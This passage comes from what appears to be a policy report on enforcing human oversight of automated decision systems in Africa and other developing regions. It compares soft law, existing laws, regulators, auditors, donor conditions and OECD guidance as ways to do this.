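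A company still has a conflict of interest when it advises on rules that may later apply to it. But the evidence doesn't show that Google weakened human oversight in Nigeria. Most African strategies lack binding duties, whoever helped to write them. Nigeria also had a cloud computing policy in 2019, so its interest in the cloud predates Google's advice. A cloud-first policy affects where an agency keeps its data, not whether an official reviews its decisions. Governments need some advice from companies because companies know how the systems work. Publishing each company's proposals would let others see which ones the government adopted.

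Donor funding may help to explain why some countries have detailed plans and nobody to carry them out. A donor can pay for a strategy in one grant, whereas inspectors need salaries every year. UNESCO and Germany's development agency, GIZ, worked with Ghana, Rwanda and Bangladesh on AI policy. Just Security reports that UNESCO also helped with Zimbabwe's 2026 strategy, with money from an American foundation, but that the strategy had no budget of its own.

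### Independence and willingness

Many African data protection authorities answer to political appointees instead of parliament, and Kimumwe thinks this weakens them. If so, the authorities should be more willing to act against companies than against ministries. The few known cases fit this pattern. The Kenyan and Nigerian fines were against private lenders, while Kenya's High Court, rather than the regulator, suspended the government's digital identity scheme, Huduma Namba. But regulators may have fined lenders because they get more complaints about them.

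Brazil's National Council of Justice complicates this explanation. It is part of the judiciary, which it supervises, so it lacks the kind of independence that campaigners usually want, but it can discipline judges. Having clear powers and using them regularly may matter as much as formal independence.

Steps that are nearly free help show whether a government is unable or unwilling to act. Publishing Galdon Clavell and Magaard's audit of the child-welfare model would have cost almost nothing, so lack of money can't explain why the institutions that commissioned it have kept it private. Peru's lack of fines is less clear evidence, because passing a statute costs little but requires a majority in congress, and the decree is only a year old.

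Some governments also want to use AI without restrictions. Indonesia introduced facial recognition for law enforcement without a legal framework, according to Chowdhury and Das. This is also true of developed countries such as Canada and Australia, which exempt national security or intelligence work from their own AI rules.

Often the explanations can't be separated. Rwanda's office may have stayed closed because there was no money, donors preferred other projects, or ministers had other priorities. Deciding between these would require knowing what the ministry asked for and what the government funded instead. The six explanations also overlap, and a handful of countries is too few to test them. The evidence supports only a rough division. Political choices, including the wish to attract investors, explain better than capacity does why many texts aren't binding. Capacity, independence and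 legal powers better explain why binding texts lack a working enforcer, while copying explains the least by itself.

### Is soft law a mistake?

A government may have good reasons to start with guidelines. The OECD says that countries don't need comprehensive AI laws immediately, because strengthening existing laws is often more feasible. Guidelines are also easier to correct than laws. Onunga's worry about legislating too early is reasonable, because once a law creates an office with a director, a budget and a building, that office is hard to abolish.

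Binding rules can also fail. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that fewer than 5% of covered employers did so. They add that the law requires testing only of overall results, so a tool can pass and still treat particular groups badly. Richer governments are also late. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk AI, and it would be unfair to judge Kenya or Bangladesh by a standard that the EU hasn't met.

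But soft law works as a first step only if governments follow it with further measures. Indonesia's strategy is six years old. Ghana launched its strategy in October 2023, the cabinet approved it in February 2026, and in April the office it promised still didn't exist. Guidelines also give organisations little reason to make an effort. In 13 assessments of AI projects in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, Galdon Clavell and Magaard found teams that willingly shared their code and data, but a team that fixed every problem got no certificate, advantage in winning contracts or better access to funding.

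Chowdhury and Das object that a framework nobody can enforce leads people to believe they are protected when they aren't. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to a statute without a regulator. A guideline openly described as voluntary may mislead people less.

Soft law therefore seems most suitable for questions that nobody can answer yet, such as how many decisions a hospital should sample or how to train its reviewers. It is a poor substitute for binding law where the need is already clear. A government doesn't need years of experiments to establish that when software refuses people a benefit, they need someone with the power to change the decision.

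### What each remedy would supply

No single remedy provides all four elements of a strong requirement: a binding duty, a named party responsible for meeting it, defined powers for the overseer, and a working enforcer.

| Remedy | What it could supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| One funded regulator and a few sectors | A working enforcer | A binding duty, where the country has none |
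| Existing banking, electronic-transactions and data protection rules | A binding duty and a duty-holder, sometimes with an enforcer | Usually the overseer's powers |
| Shared regional experts | Skills for the enforcer | Legal power to inspect and punish |
| Local auditors | Evidence for the enforcer and information for the overseer | Anyone obliged to act on the findings |
| Conditions on donor funding | A temporary enforcer for the projects a donor pays for | All other systems, and the same ones after the grant ends |
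| OECD guidance | Wording for duties and powers | Binding force and an enforcer |

### One regulator and a few sectors

Chowdhury and Das want governments to begin with one well-funded regulator that has real authority, and to concentrate on two or three sectors. They also recommend making government databases compatible and training civil servants before an agency starts using AI. Onunga similarly suggests that a Kenyan AI commissioner start with digital finance, healthcare and government decisions, then expand.

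Neither gives a cost, but a small team need not be expensive. If 20 inspectors cost $30,000 a year each, including equipment and travel, they would cost $3 million over five years, about 4% of the estimated cost of Rwanda's AI policy. Rwanda had raised less than $3 million by 2023, so it would have to fund the inspectors ahead of some of the policy's other projects.

The Brazilian courts are the closest thing to evidence for this approach, because one existing body, the council, enforces one set of rules in one field. But they may not be typical, since the council already had authority over judges. Starting narrowly also leaves people out. If Kenya began with finance, Achieng could get help, but a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool would have to wait.

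### Laws that already exist

Using existing laws is faster than passing new ones, and some already cover automated decisions. Zambia's and Rwanda's data protection laws both give people a right to human intervention when software alone makes a significant decision about them. Rwandans therefore have a legal right to human intervention even though the country's AI policy is not binding.

Laws on electronic transactions might also strengthen oversight, though less obviously. Botswana's 2014 act makes a business responsible for messages from a system it programmed to operate automatically, so a lender would find it harder to blame the computer for refusing a loan. But the business can avoid responsibility by proving that the system didn't run its program properly, so the act may be weakest when the software malfunctions. Many such laws in Africa also let people correct or withdraw an electronic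 message. A borrower could use this right to fix an income she mistyped, but not to challenge a model's misjudgment of her income.

Banking rules may be the most useful. Since the 2008 financial crisis, many African banks have built up teams that check the models they use for financial risk. A central bank could extend these checks to lending software by making it a licence condition that a loan officer can reverse a refusal and that the bank records how often loan officers do so. The condition would give the overseer the powers that data protection laws usually leave out, and the central bank could enforce it through its normal inspections.

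Industry codes can also leave gaps. South Africa's data protection regulator has approved a code for credit bureaus, under which members do not provide credit decisions "or even the basis for a decision". SCHUFA made a similar argument about its scores, and the EU's highest court rejected it. The code for South African banks at least acknowledges that they use automated decisions, and it includes commitments on transparency and complaints.

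Sources disagree about how far existing laws can go. Kimumwe wants laws written specifically for AI, and Onunga points out that none of Kenya's current regulators can follow a system through its whole life. The OECD thinks that where regulators have little capacity, better enforcement of existing laws may achieve more than new institutions. The OECD has the stronger case on human oversight, at least for lending, because the main problem is how the lender uses the system, and the central bank already supervises lenders. But Onunga is probably right that testing a model before it is sold requires a new mandate.

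### Sharing experts and training auditors

Several small countries could share specialists who design tests and train inspectors, while each national regulator keeps the power to act on the results. The OECD recommends similar regional coordination, though mainly for computing power, standards and data. The arrangement should probably be informal at first, because a treaty can take years to enter into force, as the African Union's data protection convention did. Masakhane, a network of African researchers founded in 2018, has produced open tests covering over 100 African languages without a treaty.

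Shared experts would sometimes need data from other countries, which privacy laws can make difficult to obtain. Dias describes a Kenyan research organisation that had to use costly techniques to test AI without moving personal data. The experts could avoid some of these problems by travelling to the regulator or using invented cases.

Local auditors could make overseers more effective by telling them where a system fails. For example, the developers of the child-welfare model reported a score of 0.94, which measures how well the model ranks children by risk, not how often its predictions are correct. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found that, at the threshold the authorities used, the model detected 73% of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. The authorities separated about three in every 1,000 children. If those rates held for all 3.9 million children, the model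 would miss about 3,200 of the 11,700 separated. A caseworker who knew this would be less likely to ignore a child just because the model hadn't flagged her.

An audit of Robot Laura, the Brazilian hospital software, recommended warning staff that it underestimates the risk for women aged 18 to 39. Nurses can use that warning immediately, without understanding how the software works.

Audits like these can be fairly cheap. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe theirs as small projects on modest budgets. Broad tests of language models cost much more. One by Stanford researchers cost $38,001 in access fees and used about 19,500 hours of computing. Checking human oversight requires little of either, because the auditor mainly examines workloads, records and a sample of decisions. Dias recommends starting with checks on how an organisation manages AI.

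Training auditors won't help much if nobody has to hire them. The UK had 84 specialised AI assurance companies in 2024. One practitioner whom Dias interviewed said that in developing countries, the companies that assess their AI are mainly those with foreign clients, and that they do it because of rules such as the EU's. Without local demand, newly trained auditors may move abroad. A government could create some demand by requiring an independent check of each system that decides on benefits, and by making the results public.

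### Donors and the OECD

Donors could create the same demand without waiting for a law. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that funding for AI in development comes to $350–600 million a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions. They know of no funder that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. Setting aside 2% of this funding for evaluation would provide $7–12 million a year, which could pay for many audits in regions that have published fewer than 20 in a decade.

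Some evidence from medicine suggests that such conditions work. In 2005, the editors of leading journals began to publish trial results only if researchers had registered the trial in advance. Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite research on large, publicly funded heart trials, in which the share reporting a benefit fell from 57% before registration became compulsory to 8% afterwards. Other changes may have contributed, but registration made disappointing results harder to hide.

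A donor would have to require publication as well as evaluation. An international funder prompted the audit of the child-welfare model, but that didn't get the report published. Donor conditions also make a ministry answerable to a foreign institution instead of its own citizens, and they don't cover a bank that buys software with its own money. Aid is falling too, as officials at the Nairobi workshop noted, so a regulator that depends on it could lose its inspectors within a few years.

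The OECD is preparing an AI policy toolkit and recommends regular exchanges between African officials, as well as standards for what regulators should know about AI. These measures are inexpensive, and through the exchanges an official in Lusaka could learn from a colleague in Nairobi which oversight clauses caused trouble. The toolkit isn't finished, so there is no evidence yet of what it achieves. It could give a ministry good wording for an overseer's powers, but the ministry would still have to persuade the finance minister to pay for the inspectors.
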